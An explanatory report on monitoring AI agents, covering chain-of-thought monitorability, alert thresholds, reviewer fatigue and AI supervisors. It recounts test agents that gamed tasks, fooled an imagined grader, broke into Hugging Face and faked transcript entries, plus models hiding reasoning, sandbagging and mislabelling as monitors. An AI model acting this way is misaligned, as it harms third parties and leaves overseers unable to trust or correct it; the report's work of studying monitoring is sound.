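*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a chain of thought can be inadequate for monitoring. The relevant information may be missing, or the monitor may be unable to understand it. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. Guan and colleagues argue that monitoring does not require complete faithfulness. For example, a model doing long multiplication may skip the step 2 × 2 = 4. Its chain of thought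 is then not a full account of its computation, but a monitor that knows 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow it.

Leaving a step out of the written reasoning matters little if the step is a multiplication, but it matters a great deal if the step is the decision to cheat. Korbak and colleagues accept that a model might write down only innocent-looking reasoning and leave out the incriminating part. A chain of thought that describes cheating is therefore good evidence of cheating, but one that describes nothing wrong is much weaker evidence of innocence.

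Monitoring a model's reasoning also depends on access to its full text. OpenAI compared its models with three whose developers make that text available, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a small DeepSeek R1 model and Kimi K2 Thinking. Where a developer withholds it, customers have to rely on the developer's own monitoring.

### Internal activations

A language model passes long lists of numbers, called activations, through a series of layers. These activations exist whether or not the model writes anything down. The simplest way to read them is a linear probe. Researchers collect activations from examples they have already labelled, say as honest or deceptive, and use them to fit a list of weights *w*, one for each number, and a constant *b*. For a new list of activations *h*, the probe computes the score *w* · *h* + *b* and flags the case if the score is high enough. This takes very little extra computation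 because the model has to compute *h* anyway.

A probe could in principle detect something that appears in neither the actions nor the chain of thought. But a high score means only that the activations resemble those in the examples labelled deceptive, and good examples are hard to collect from a model that deceives well. Running a probe also requires access to the model's internals, which a customer who rents the model over the internet does not have.

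Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the internal computations that produce a model's behaviour. Korbak and colleagues wrote in 2025 that turning this work into reliable tools for overseeing agents would take further breakthroughs. Developers have since begun to use simple probes in some products, but the more advanced methods remain largely experimental. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary on one of OpenAI's recent models, argues that the company has no promising substitute ready if chains of thought stop being informative, although it is investing in other methods.

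### Messages between agents

Agents working on the same job send each other instructions, questions and results, currently mostly as text. A monitor can read these messages wherever the official messaging tool records them. The messages can show things that no single agent's log would, such as who assigned a task or how a bad idea spread.

Monitoring is useful only if the monitor knows where to look. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep most of these agents isolated from one another. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that roughly 1,200 of the agents had shared an unauthorised message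 board. The agents had improvised it inside Artifactory, a service that OpenAI provided for installing software, and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in under a week.

Monitoring messages between agents requires understanding them as well as finding them. Many were strings of capitals and task numbers that seemed to contain too little context for anyone to understand, yet METR often observed other agents understanding them immediately. METR suggests this was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks, and so shared context that an outside reader lacks.

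OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that planned to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system but paused, reasoning that its task did not cover harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. A monitor that recorded only the first agent's commands would have captured the pause and the attack, but not the reasoning or the message behind them.

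### Measuring monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a research paper that OpenAI conducted and summarised in 2025, attempts to measure how well AI systems can be monitored. It presents 13 evaluations of three types, covering 24 test environments.

- **Intervention tests** make a controlled change to the task, such as adding a hint that points to one answer. The model attempts the task with and without the change. If its behaviour differs, the monitor has to work out from the evidence that the change was the reason.
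- **Process tests** use tasks with only a few routes to a solution, such as a maths problem that requires certain theorems. Human experts list the routes in advance, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- **Outcome-property tests** concern something that researchers can check independently, such as whether a program really solves a problem or merely tricks the grader. The monitor has to predict this from the model's reasoning or actions.

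The score has to penalise a monitor that flags everything as well as one that flags nothing. OpenAI's measure, *g-mean²*, does this by multiplying two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cases with the monitored property that are flagged. The true negative rate is the share of cases without it that are not flagged, which equals one minus the false alarm rate. Multiplying the two rates gives a single score. A monitor that flags 90% of cheating and does not flag 80% of honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

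Intervention tests need an adjustment, because the model might have given the hinted answer anyway. Let *p*₁ be the probability of that answer with the hint and *p*₀ the probability without it. The total effect of the hint is *p*₁ − *p*₀, and the share of hinted answers that the hint must have caused is at least

*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

If the model gives the hinted answer 80% of the time with the hint and 20% without it, the share of hinted answers due to the hint, *R*, is (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.75. A monitor should not be expected to attribute the remaining quarter to the hint. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) allows for this by dividing the share of hinted answers that the monitor attributes to the hint by *R* and capping the result at 1. A monitor that attributes 60% of hinted answers to the hint would score 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8.

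Small samples distorted the scores in OpenAI's version. Each question gets 30 runs with the change and 30 without, so a change that does nothing will often appear to have a small effect by chance. The monitor's score then falls because it missed an influence that never existed. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the runs to decide whether the effect is real, requiring it to exceed 1.96 standard errors, and calculate the score from the other 40%. Using the same runs for both would favour questions on which chance had exaggerated the effect.

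The correction removed one alarming result from a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse than it can. Late in a training run, the effect of the intervention had shrunk almost to nothing, so there was very little sandbagging left to find. Before the correction, scores had seemed to fall at that point, as though the model were learning to conceal what it was doing.

#### What the tests found

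In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Monitors also did better when given more time to reason, and for one OpenAI model, o4-mini, they improved faster with that time when they could read the chain of thought. The main exception was a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, where monitorability was very low.

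Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI also asked a model follow-up questions after it had answered, including "Did you do something sketchy?" This improved the monitor's results, but less so when the monitor saw only the model's reply without the new chain of thought. The replies apparently revealed less than the chains of thought did.

The most practical finding is that a developer who would otherwise run a large model at low reasoning effort can often run a smaller one at higher effort, get similar results and have a system that is easier to monitor. OpenAI tested this on a family of models whose pretraining, the initial phase of learning from large amounts of data, varied about a hundredfold in computing power. It then trained each model with reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding tasks, ran the models at several levels of reasoning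 effort and compared them at equal ability. Larger models are probably harder to monitor because they do more computation for every word they write, which leaves more room for reasoning in their activations.

The smaller model uses more computing power because it has to write much more. A developer who spent that extra power on the larger model instead would get slightly better answers. OpenAI calls this disadvantage the "monitorability tax". It may be worth accepting for an agent with access to a hospital's records, but not for one that suggests film titles. The evidence that this trade-off exists seems stronger than the evidence for its exact size, because OpenAI trained each model only once, one of the middle-sized models did not fit the trend, and the comparison ignored how long users would have to wait.

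### Useful but fragile

Korbak and colleagues, about forty researchers from AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, gave the best-known argument for relying on chains of thought, and for not relying on them too much. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Today's language models cannot complete a sufficiently long series of reasoning steps without writing some of them down.
2. Many of the most severe kinds of misbehaviour probably require reasoning of that length.
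3. Models learn from human language, so by default people can understand what they write.
4. Models also tend to write out reasoning when they do not strictly need to.
5. So a monitor that reads chains of thought can catch some serious misbehaviour that would otherwise go unnoticed.
6. All of this depends on how developers build and train models now, and it could change.
7. So developers should use this evidence, keep measuring how good it is and combine it with other safeguards.

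The claim that long reasoning has to be written down is based on the design of the transformer, which nearly all leading language models use. A transformer passes information upwards through a fixed stack of layers. The model can only send a result from the top layer back to the bottom for further work by writing it as text and reading it back, much as people write down intermediate results in long division. This constraint is a stronger basis for monitoring than a tendency to write out reasoning, which a model could lose. However, it guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text, and the incriminating part may still be missing.

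Severe harm does not always require long reasoning. Sabotage that has to escape detection for weeks probably takes planning, but an agent with the right password can delete a company's records with one command. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that more such cases will arise as people trust agents with more important work.

Four changes could make a model's written reasoning less useful for monitoring. Much more reinforcement learning might let the reasoning drift away from readable English, since only the answer is rewarded. Developers might train the reasoning directly, for example to make it shorter or less offensive. Training the answer to look good might also change the reasoning, because the same parts of the model produce both. Finally, new architectures might let models reason at length without writing the reasoning down.

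In two large reinforcement learning runs that OpenAI tested in 2025, monitorability rose at first and then changed little. This mildly eases the worry that such training makes models harder to monitor, but two runs are limited evidence, and OpenAI warned that a much larger scale could give a different result.

Whether developers should train the reasoning directly is disputed. A model penalized for writing "let's cheat" might stop cheating, which would make it safer, or it might keep cheating without writing about it, and the developer would lose the evidence. Korbak and colleagues would accept such training if it brought a dramatic gain in alignment for a small loss of monitorability. But a developer would normally check for that gain partly by reading the chain of thought, which the training may have made less reliable.

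### Findings from late 2026

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who wrote the technical report behind it, add that some are weakening faster than they expected. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's admission that its standard tests found less incriminating information about misbehaviour in Astra's chain of thought than in that of earlier models.

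According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its reasoning. The best model AISI had previously tested managed problems of about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the model took.

This is compatible with the claim that sufficiently long reasoning has to be written down, but it raises the length at which that applies. A self-contained maths problem also differs from a plan that has to adapt to events over several days, so the figure does not mean 40 minutes of unwritten scheming. Even so, the working for a 20-minute problem is no longer reliably visible to a monitor, as it once was.

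OpenAI suggested in 2025 that larger models might do more of their reasoning in their activations. If so, a developer could lose some monitorability by making models bigger, even while avoiding training the chain of thought. This may be hard to avoid, because making models bigger is one of the main ways to make them more capable.

AISI also asked models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Researchers call success at such tasks "chain-of-thought controllability". The name can mislead, because it refers to a model's control over its own text, not people's control over the model. Supervisors would prefer models to have less of it. In earlier tests, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at this and did worse when they reasoned for longer, which the company took as good news for monitoring. 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models do better but still struggle to keep it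 up over reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of words. AISI gave the models explicit instructions, so its results show what models can do when asked, not how often they do it unprompted.

It is also uncertain how much this ability harms monitoring. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models on six of OpenAI's monitorability tests and found that the relationship depended on the test and the kind of control the researchers requested. For instance, a model that is good at writing in a requested style may not be good at hiding a motive.

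凤凰网科技 reports that recent models also more often got past monitors with access only to their actions than earlier models did. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. It also found that models sometimes perform differently when they are monitored, so good behaviour under observation may not carry over to unmonitored settings.

### The Hugging Face incident

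In July 2026, OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors covered many of its large training runs and a significant majority of the coding agents its staff used, but they did not cover the cybersecurity tests in which the attack on Hugging Face began.

The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". The tasks were meant to be solvable, but its creators estimate that about 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. METR found that agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, discovered one another and began to cooperate. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They expected a grader to read their records and disqualify them, although OpenAI had never implemented such a check. They spent the following days looking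 for ways to fool this grader, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked.

About 700 agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of them ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available. According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, nearly a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, and connected it to the attack the next day.

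OpenAI says that the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. METR's investigation did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards, so this claim rests on OpenAI's word. It is plausible, because the agents described what they were doing in their reasoning so openly that even a simple monitor could have flagged it. One wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token", and added that this was arguably unauthorised.

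Two factors limit what this result shows. First, OpenAI used what it learned from its investigation to improve its monitor's ability to recognise this sort of behaviour, so the August system may have been better at detecting it than anything available in July. Second, the agents were not trying to hide their reasoning. METR found that many intended to falsify the record of their actions but seemed to assume that the grader would not read their thoughts. The incident is therefore close to the easiest case for a chain-of-thought monitor.

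The records of actions were less trustworthy. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined, about 7%, contained commands or results that an agent had faked. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The transcripts were also so long that METR had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR was not confident it would have noticed if the model had misled it.

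OpenAI could also have monitored actions. Its coding product, Codex, has a mode in which a second model reviews risky commands before they run. Early experiments suggest that this mode would have flagged most of the dangerous commands in this case, but it was not running during the tests either. Companies have a good reason to switch off some safeguards in such tests, because they want to measure what a model can do without them, and a safeguard that blocks the model interferes with that measurement. A monitor that only reads the model's reasoning and alerts staff need not interfere with it.

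OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It aims to eventually monitor every workload in which a model has access to tools. That would close the gap that mattered most in July, if someone acts on what the monitors find.

On 27 June, eleven days before the appearance of the message board that METR studied, a security tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run, and the agents continued until they overloaded Artifactory on 4 July.

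## When monitoring should raise an alert

The alert that OpenAI received on 27 June was correct, but the run continued. An alert is a signal for a person or program to attend to a possible problem. Its usefulness depends on the decision that follows, which depends partly on how many other alerts the same people have had to handle.

Alerts are easy to confuse with log entries, explanations and automatic blocks. If an agent tries to delete a company's customer database, an alert pages an engineer. A log entry records the attempt for anyone who later looks for it. An explanation, such as the agent's chain of thought, helps the engineer judge the attempt, but only if the engineer already knows about it. An automatic block refuses the command without waiting for anyone. A request for approval alerts the engineer and makes the agent wait until someone answers.

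Storage is cheap enough for a company to log everything its agents do, but each alert takes up some of a person's time, so the company can't send one for every action.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

The standard way to think about this trade-off is signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, describe four possible outcomes of a decision under uncertainty. For a monitor they are:

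| | Harmful action | Harmless action |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No alert** | Miss | Correct silence |

Suppose the monitor gives every action a suspicion score. Harmful actions usually score higher than harmless ones, but the scores overlap, since a command that clears out old test files can look much like one that destroys real records. *Sensitivity* is how well the scores separate the two groups. A common measure is *d′*, the distance between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations. The *threshold* is the score above which the monitor raises an alert. Lowering it catches more harmful actions but also causes more false alarms. Only a more sensitive monitor can reduce both misses and false alarms at once.

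Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, measured this trade-off in the "auto mode" of its coding agent, Claude Code, where a program reviews risky actions in place of the user. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a fast first filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real cases in which the agent exceeded its instructions. Adding a slower second check of whatever the filter flagged cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The miss rates come from only 52 cases, so the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

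The best threshold depends on how common harm is and what each error costs. Lynn and colleagues give the expected value of a threshold as

EV = α[*h* · P(hit) + *m* · P(miss)] + (1 − α)[*a* · P(false alarm) + *j* · P(correct silence)]

Here α is the base rate, the share of actions that are harmful, and *h*, *m*, *a* and *j* are the values of the four outcomes. P(hit) and P(miss) are probabilities for a harmful action, and the other two are probabilities for a harmless one. To maximise this value, the monitor should raise an alert when the score is at least β times as likely to come from a harmful action as from a harmless one. *Atomoxetine modulates the relationship between perceptual abilities and response bias*, a study of decisions made by monkeys, gives the formula:

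β = (1 − α)/α × (*j* − *a*)/(*h* − *m*)

The first fraction measures how rare harm is. The second compares how bad a false alarm is with how bad a miss is. If half of all actions are harmful and the two errors are equally bad, β is 1, and the monitor should raise an alert whenever an action is more likely harmful than harmless. If one action in 100,000 is harmful and a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, β is about 10. The monitor should then not raise an alert on weak evidence, even though a miss is much worse. If a miss is instead a million times as bad, β falls to about 0.1, and an alert is worthwhile even when the score is mild evidence that the action is harmless.

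The formula's main weakness here is that it treats every false alarm as equally harmful. The thousandth false alarm of the day probably does more harm than the first, because by then it also makes the reviewer more likely to dismiss a real one.

### A fleet of agents

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor catches 95% of harmful actions and has a false alarm rate of 1%, which sounds good. Each day it produces

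- 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 true alerts, on average
- 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 false alerts

About one alert in 1,050 is true. At two minutes each, reviewing all the alerts takes about 334 hours a day, or 42 people working eight-hour shifts without breaks. Each reviewer would see a true alert about once every four or five shifts.

For half the alerts to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 105,000. The company would then get 19 alerts a day, which one person could review in under 40 minutes. But if the company only raised the threshold until half the alerts were true, it would catch just 3 or so of the 10 harmful actions, assuming, as the simplest version of the theory does, that the scores of harmful and harmless actions follow bell curves of equal width. To keep catching 95% with half the alerts true, it would need a monitor with a *d′* of about 5.9 instead of 4.0.

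The company may need only one alert in a hundred to be true, rather than half. It would still have to cut the false alarm rate to about 1 in 1,060, about a tenth of the original rate, but four people could then review the alerts.

The same monitor would look excellent in a test where half the actions were harmful, because 99% of its alerts would then be true. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that benchmarks generally include far more harm than occurs in deployment, so the share of true alerts on a benchmark reveals little about the share in use. The paper adds that operators in practice choose a false alarm rate to fit the number of alerts they can review. Five people working eight hours each can review 1,200 of the fleet's alerts a day, which allows a false alarm rate of about 0.12%. Some monitors cannot be set that low. If a monitor gives its highest possible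 score to 0.5% of harmless actions, any threshold that produces alerts will have a false alarm rate of at least 0.5%.

### Estimating a monitor's errors

These calculations assume that the company knows its monitor's error rates. Researchers often report the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that this measure can be misleading. Gao tested monitors that read a model's internal activations while an agent was exposed to planted text meant to hijack it. One monitor scored 0.92 but, with its threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, caught none of the 38 cases that contained a harmful attempt. Two others, with thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate, had actual rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on new cases.

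A ranking score averages over all possible thresholds, but an operator has to choose one, usually one that keeps false alarms rare. Gao's test included fewer than the 40 harmful cases planned and judged each monitor on sets of ten attempts instead of single runs. It therefore shows that a gap between the ranking score and performance at a chosen threshold can occur, but not how often it does.

False alarms also accumulate over a long task. If each harmless step has a probability *p* of setting one off, and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one in *n* steps is

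1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a monitor has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm at each step, a harmless task of 10 steps has a 40% chance of triggering at least one, and a task of 20 steps has a 64% chance. A company that reviews whole tasks should therefore measure false alarms per task.

Showing that a false alarm rate is low also takes a lot of evidence. By Gao's formula, an operator who wants 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than *f* needs at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *f*) independent harmless cases. That is 59 cases for a 5% rate and about 315,000 for the fleet's target of 1 in 105,000. Steps from the same session are not independent, so a thousand of them would not count as a thousand cases.

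Misses are harder to estimate than false alarms because they raise no alert for anyone to review. The fleet's monitor misses one harmful action every two days, among nearly two million actions that raise no alert. A random sample of those actions would almost never include a miss, so the operator needs to test the monitor on examples already known to be harmful.

AISI took this approach with a monitor for cheating in its hacking tests. The monitor, described in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, is a language model that reads the full record of a run and labels both the run and its individual actions. Staff revised it several times to reduce false positives, then estimated how often it missed cheating by running it on examples that people had identified by hand. AISI treats the resulting counts of cheating as lower bounds, which seems right. The examples include only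 cheating that people spotted, so the estimate is weak evidence of how often the monitor misses cheating too subtle for people to notice.

Asking the models would not have filled the gap. When asked, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often had not mentioned it in their reasoning. AISI had one advantage over the company with the fleet, because every model it analysed tried to cheat in some of the tests, so true alerts were not as rare as one in a thousand.

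### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Intensive care units have dealt with excessive alerts for much longer than AI companies. Their equipment produces about 820 alarms per patient per day, or one every 105 seconds, and sometimes as many as 1,503, according to figures cited in *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*. More than 80% call for no clinical intervention. Staff who hear too many of these become desensitised and may respond late or not at all, which researchers call alarm fatigue. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, cites an estimate that intensive care nurses spend 35% of their working time reacting to alarms.

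The evidence on whether alarm equipment is accurate is mixed. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites one study in which 70.8% of alarms were valid and 15.3% were false, and another in which only 16.9% had properly identified a change in the patient or a problem with a machine. Part of the disagreement is probably about what counts as a good alarm. According to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, the international standard for medical alarms calls an alarm actionable if staff are expected to intervene within a set time to prevent or counteract a patient's deterioration. An alarm can be accurate without being actionable, for example when a patient's oxygen dips briefly and recovers within seconds.

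The same distinction applies to AI agents. A monitor may correctly report that an agent has opened a file of passwords, even though the user asked it to. To prevent this alert, the company would have to change its rule about which events trigger one, because a more accurate monitor would still raise it.

Fatigue seems to depend on the proportion of false alarms as well as their number. *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* cites research in which fatigue increased as the share of false alarms rose from 30% to 70%. In the fleet example, 99.9% of alarms are false.

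### Approval requests from AI agents

Most people who use AI agents see alerts in the form of permission requests. Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic earlier reported a figure of 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97% of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust, and approval rates alone can't show which explanation is right. To test whether users are paying attention, someone has to insert a request they should refuse and check whether they approve it.

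Anthropic had a research vendor run a study with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

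Fatigue may explain part of the decline, but not all of it, because about 83% of the testers who met the command early on also approved it. They may have already been in the habit of approving commands, failed to understand this one, or cared little about a test environment that held none of their own work. Anthropic published the result to support making auto mode the default, and the testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for the test setting alone to explain.

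Carelessness about permissions seems to be common outside the laboratory too. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, such as running commands or reading sensitive files. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did, so many would have had trouble finding out afterwards what they had approved.

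A more favourable reading is that experienced users supervise differently. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections. Wu and colleagues similarly found that 65% of developers stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task or taken a wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. People seem to monitor agents more for the quality of their work than for safety.

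If reviewers tire, sending them more requests can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who judges the first 25 requests perfectly and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer saw every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw only 64% of actions. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among dozens of routine ones.

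Turan acknowledges that these results follow from the assumed decline, not from observing people. Anthropic's testers give some support for a decline, but they were far from perfect even at the start. If a fresh reviewer catches only 17% of dangerous requests, reducing the number of requests will help less than the simulation suggests.

### Fewer and better alerts

Grading alerts by severity is the most familiar remedy. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. It blocks some actions, allows low-risk ones, and refers the rest to a person. The gate is only as reliable as this sorting. Yan tested a program that classified agents' tools by their consequences, and found that it would have let through 14% of the tools that a "never" rule was meant to stop. People also misjudge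 severity, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June.

Grouping alerts saves more time. If a thousand of the fleet's false alerts come from one backup script, a reviewer can settle them all in a few minutes, but would also dismiss a harmful action that resembles the script. Asking users to approve a plan instead of each step also groups decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, so they give plans more thought. But many of those rejections may only mean that the user preferred another design, and approving a plan offers little protection if the agent departs from it.

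Reviewing a random 1% of the fleet's alerts would take just over three hours a day, but would find a harmful action only about once every ten or eleven days. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to prevent harm, though it is a reasonable way to learn what the false alerts have in common.

Asking only before irreversible steps looks like the best of these remedies, mainly because it raises the base rate of harmful actions among those checked. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, only 0.8% of nearly a million agent actions appeared irreversible. In the fleet, that would be 8,000 actions a day, and asking a person about every one would still take 267 hours. But if all 10 harmful actions were among them, and the company's original monitor checked only these 8,000 with the same error rates, it would produce about 80 false alerts and 9.5 true ones, which one person could review in three hours.

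That calculation is optimistic because a language model made the 0.8% estimate by looking at actions one at a time, and some harmful actions will look reversible. For example, reading a file doesn't change it, but nobody can undo a leak of its contents. Developers seem to want something like this arrangement, since 65% of those surveyed by Wu and colleagues wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

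It is less clear that people answer rare requests more carefully. In Yan's experiment, people who decided on only 10 actions blocked no more overreach than those who decided on all 18. Neither number is large enough to tire anyone much, so this is weak evidence about fatigue, but it suggests that showing fewer prompts does not by itself produce better decisions. What the prompt shows probably matters too. Developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve several of the riskiest kinds of action, perhaps because they were used to having something concrete to check.

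Companies can also remove the need for an agent to ask permission. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cut the number of permission prompts by 84%. This is safe only if the sandbox is configured correctly. An "always allow" button also cuts prompts, but it requires the user to trust the agent with more.

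Another option is to make false alarms less disruptive. When auto mode blocks an action, it sends the reason back to the agent, which can look for a safer route. The user is notified only if the agent is blocked three times in a row or twenty times in a session, or if the agent decides to ask. The coding tool Cursor has a similar reviewer. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that it blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, while only about 7% of conversations involve any interruption. Making false alarms less disruptive lowers β in the formula, so the reviewer can block actions on weaker evidence. But a second AI system then makes the first judgement, and it may share the agent's mistakes.

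Some alerts don't require any understanding of the model's intentions, because the event that triggers them almost never has an innocent cause. The ordinary security alert in AISI's impossible hacking test was one of these. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to try to reach the institute's own infrastructure from an outside service, so such an alert can have very few false alarms. The alert also did not have to stop the attempt, which AISI says could have succeeded if the infrastructure had been less secure.

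## When another AI system can act as supervisor

Claude Code's auto mode and Cursor's reviewer each use one AI system to judge the actions of another. Japan's draft guidelines allow this if the supervising system is "trustworthy", but do not explain how to determine that. A supervisor needs more than good general judgment to be trustworthy, because it may still fail with the particular system it supervises, or detect a problem and not report it.

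A supervising AI needs to be competent at the judging task, make errors that are independent of the supervised system's errors, and have the integrity to report what it finds. It can meet any two of these requirements without meeting the third. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay suppliers' invoices and an AI monitor to examine each payment, which the monitor can refer to an accountant.

A small monitor model from another developer may lack only *competence*. It reports everything it identifies as suspicious, and its mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, but it lacks the knowledge of forgery needed to identify the right things.

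A monitor that is a second copy of the agent's own model may be capable and honest but not independent. Suppose it catches 95% of forged invoices in tests and accurately reports what it sees, but both copies accept any invoice whose layout matches an earlier one from the same supplier. The forgeries that fool the agent then fool the monitor too, and the monitor adds little by catching the others, because the agent would have refused to pay them anyway.

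A monitor that lacks only *integrity* might be a capable model from another developer that recognises a forged invoice and works out what is wrong with it, but reports no concerns. The model could do this without plotting against the company. Its developer may have rewarded it in training for reports that people accepted without argument, and people are less likely to dispute a report of no concerns.

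Competence and independence are easy to confuse because a lack of either leads to misses. A competent monitor has a low miss rate over all forgeries, P(miss). An independent monitor has the same miss rate for the forgeries that fooled the agent, so P(miss | agent fooled) = P(miss). A company that tests its monitor on a general collection of forgeries measures P(miss), but its losses depend on P(miss | agent fooled). The same model might supervise another developer's agent well and a copy of itself badly, so nobody can certify it as a trustworthy supervisor in general.

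Integrity is the hardest of these properties to test, because a monitor that misses a forgery produces the same report as one that notices it and doesn't report it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) lists mislabelling, along with sabotaging code and assisting fraud, among the alignment failures it describes in leading models acting as autonomous agents. Mislabelling is relevant here because much of a monitor's work is labelling.

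### The argument for AI supervisors

Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods of supervising AI systems that people cannot adequately supervise by themselves, because the systems do too much or are too capable. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, gives the cost of frequent human evaluation as one of the practical reasons for it. The argument for giving the job to other AI systems goes roughly like this:

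1. AI agents do more work, and do it faster, than people can review.
2. Judging a piece of work can be easier than doing it.
3. So a weaker AI system that people trust can supervise a stronger one that they do not yet trust.
4. A stronger system that has passed this supervision can then supervise one that is stronger still.
5. So supervision can keep up as AI systems improve.

People cannot always review the volume of records that AI systems produce. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and it searched its records for other cases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search eventually covered about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. At two minutes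 per transcript, one person would have needed about 150 years of full-time work to review them.

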